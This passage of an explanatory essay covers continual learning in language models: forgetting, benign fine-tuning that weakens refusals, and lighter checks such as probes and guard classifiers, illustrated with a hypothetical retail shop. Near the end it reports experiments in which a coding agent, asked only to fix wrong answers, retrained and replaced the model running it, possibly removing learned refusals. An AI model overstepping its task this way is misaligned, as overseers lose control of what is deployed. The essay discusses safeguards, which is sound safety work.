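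They didn't deliberately add replay, but their data included some anyway, because only 30–40% of the addresses in their snapshots were new and the rest were pages from earlier snapshots. A shop that trains only on this month's repair conversations doesn't get this accidental replay.

Average accuracy also hides changes in individual answers. The updated Llama-3.1-8B went from wrong to right on 8.2% of true-or-false questions about older news and from right to wrong on 8.5%. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, though one answer in six had changed. Some of those answers were probably guesses that happened to flip. The shop still has good reason to compare two versions reply by reply, because an update can give wrong answers to customers who previously got right ones, even when average accuracy barely changes.

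### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to daily learning. They invented 20 facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, and taught them to Qwen3-4B one at a time, making each update part of the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C.

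One experiment compared two ways of teaching a model a fact. The first repeated the same sentence in two formats. The second used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact. After all 20 updates, the model answered new questions about the first 19 facts. Some questions tested recall of the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example by saying whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

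The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on the repeated sentences and 46% after training on the varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the results were 3% and 37%. These are percentages of questions, not of facts, so the model could retain a fact for some uses and not others.

What mattered was how the researchers taught the *later* facts. They taught the model one fact by either method and then ten more by either method:

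| Teaching of the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching a fact carefully did nothing to protect it from careless teaching later. O'Neill and colleagues note that the repeated sentences also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

Placing the fact in the prompt worked much better than training it into the weights. Before any training, the model answered 4% of the questions acceptably without the relevant fact and 91% with it. After the 20 varied updates, it answered about 46% of the questions that required using a fact from memory, and 77% when the fact was put back in the prompt. The updates also lowered its score on a short test of maths, general knowledge and following instructions from 81% to 62%, so an undamaged model would have done better still with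 the fact in the prompt.

The model still retained many of the lost facts in some form. When it could no longer use a fact taught by repetition at all, the sentence stating that fact had typically kept 69% of its gain in likelihood. In about the same share of its wrong answers, the model drew on a fact it had learned later, as if a customer had asked about kettles and been told about the latest change to sofas.

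This was a hard test for learning in the weights because the model is small, the facts are strange, and no update included any earlier fact. Replaying earlier facts might have helped a great deal. But updating after every new piece of information is very similar to this test unless the developer adds something such as replay, and a shop with 20 new policies can write them down instead.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

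Forgetting also affects how a model behaves. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that customers who fine-tune a model on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in models that accept audio.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of those versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

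The kind of training data made a large difference to refusals. Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests with direct answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained on it with add-on weights. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did no harm. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for help robbing a bank with a plan, but it still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

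The shop's conversations are mostly requests followed by helpful answers, so they resemble Alpaca more than a maths exam. But the type of data is only a rough guide. Training on maths problems weakened refusals in one of the models, and repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points.

To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. They then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the customer's message, the probe worked as well as before in every version. Just before the reply began, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models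 apparently still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, but this difference had less influence on how they began to answer.

That would explain why the damage appears quickly and can be repaired quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 75%. Training models damaged in this way on ten examples of refusing lowered that share to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough.

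Using add-on weights kept the unsafe share at 2% after training on 100 harmless examples, but the share reached 45% with 5,000. Each result came from a single round of training, so neither shows what 50 small updates in a row would do. They do suggest that one safe small update doesn't guarantee that many will be safe.

All of these models are small by current standards, and neither study tested reinforcement learning, which is how Cursor updates its coding model. Refusing a plainly harmful request is one of the easier behaviors to test and restore. Training on ten examples of refusing to help a bank robber may do nothing to stop a model that has started telling customers that failed refunds went through.

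### Checks that keep up with the updates

With scheduled retraining, the shop can teach the model repairs first and then put it through a complete safety stage, the order that supporters of freezing already favour. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the refusal part of that stage could take little training. But the safety stage is also training, so it can cause forgetting too. When Öncel and colleagues trained two of their updated models to favour the better of two replies, Llama-3.1-8B lost some of the new knowledge, while OLMo2-7B gained. The shop should therefore test the model on the repairs again after the safety stage.

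A model that changes every few hours leaves no time for this. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that existing safety tests assume a model that stays the same, and cost too much to run continually. The same goes for the long reinforcement learning stage that gives a model its conduct. Chan suggests looking at lighter checks, though nobody has yet applied them to models that keep learning and they are probably not enough by themselves:

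- **Classifiers during use:** guard models already work this way.
- **Probes:** these cost a fraction as much to run as a second language model.
- **Tests of consistency:** the developer changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. This is useful when the correct answer itself changes over time. Whatever the returns period is this month, it should be the same for a polite customer and a rude one.

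Cao and colleagues' probe is a promising example. When read just before the reply begins, it ranked versions of a model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, without the model having to write any answers. It can't measure the rate of harmful answers, and its readings don't carry over from one model to another. A developer would therefore use it to decide which updates need a proper test.

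Which earlier version an update is compared with matters as much as the test. Suppose the shop sends 300 harmful requests to every new version, and the model complies with 1% of them. If one update raises this to 11%, the expected number of failures jumps from 3 to 33, which is easy to notice. But if each update adds 0.1 percentage points, the expected number rises by only 0.3 each time, which is too little to notice. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the rate has reached the same 11% without any version looking noticeably worse than the one before. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would reveal the drift.

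The shop could also include some examples of good conduct in every update, as replay does for skills. That seems sensible given how few examples it took to restore refusals, but the shop would have to keep adding examples as it learned of new kinds of misconduct.

These checks don't help if an update bypasses them. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular described experiments in which a coding agent, asked only to fix an application's wrong answers, retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* adds that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. A company that lets an agent maintain its software should therefore keep permission to release new weights separate from permission to fix a fault.
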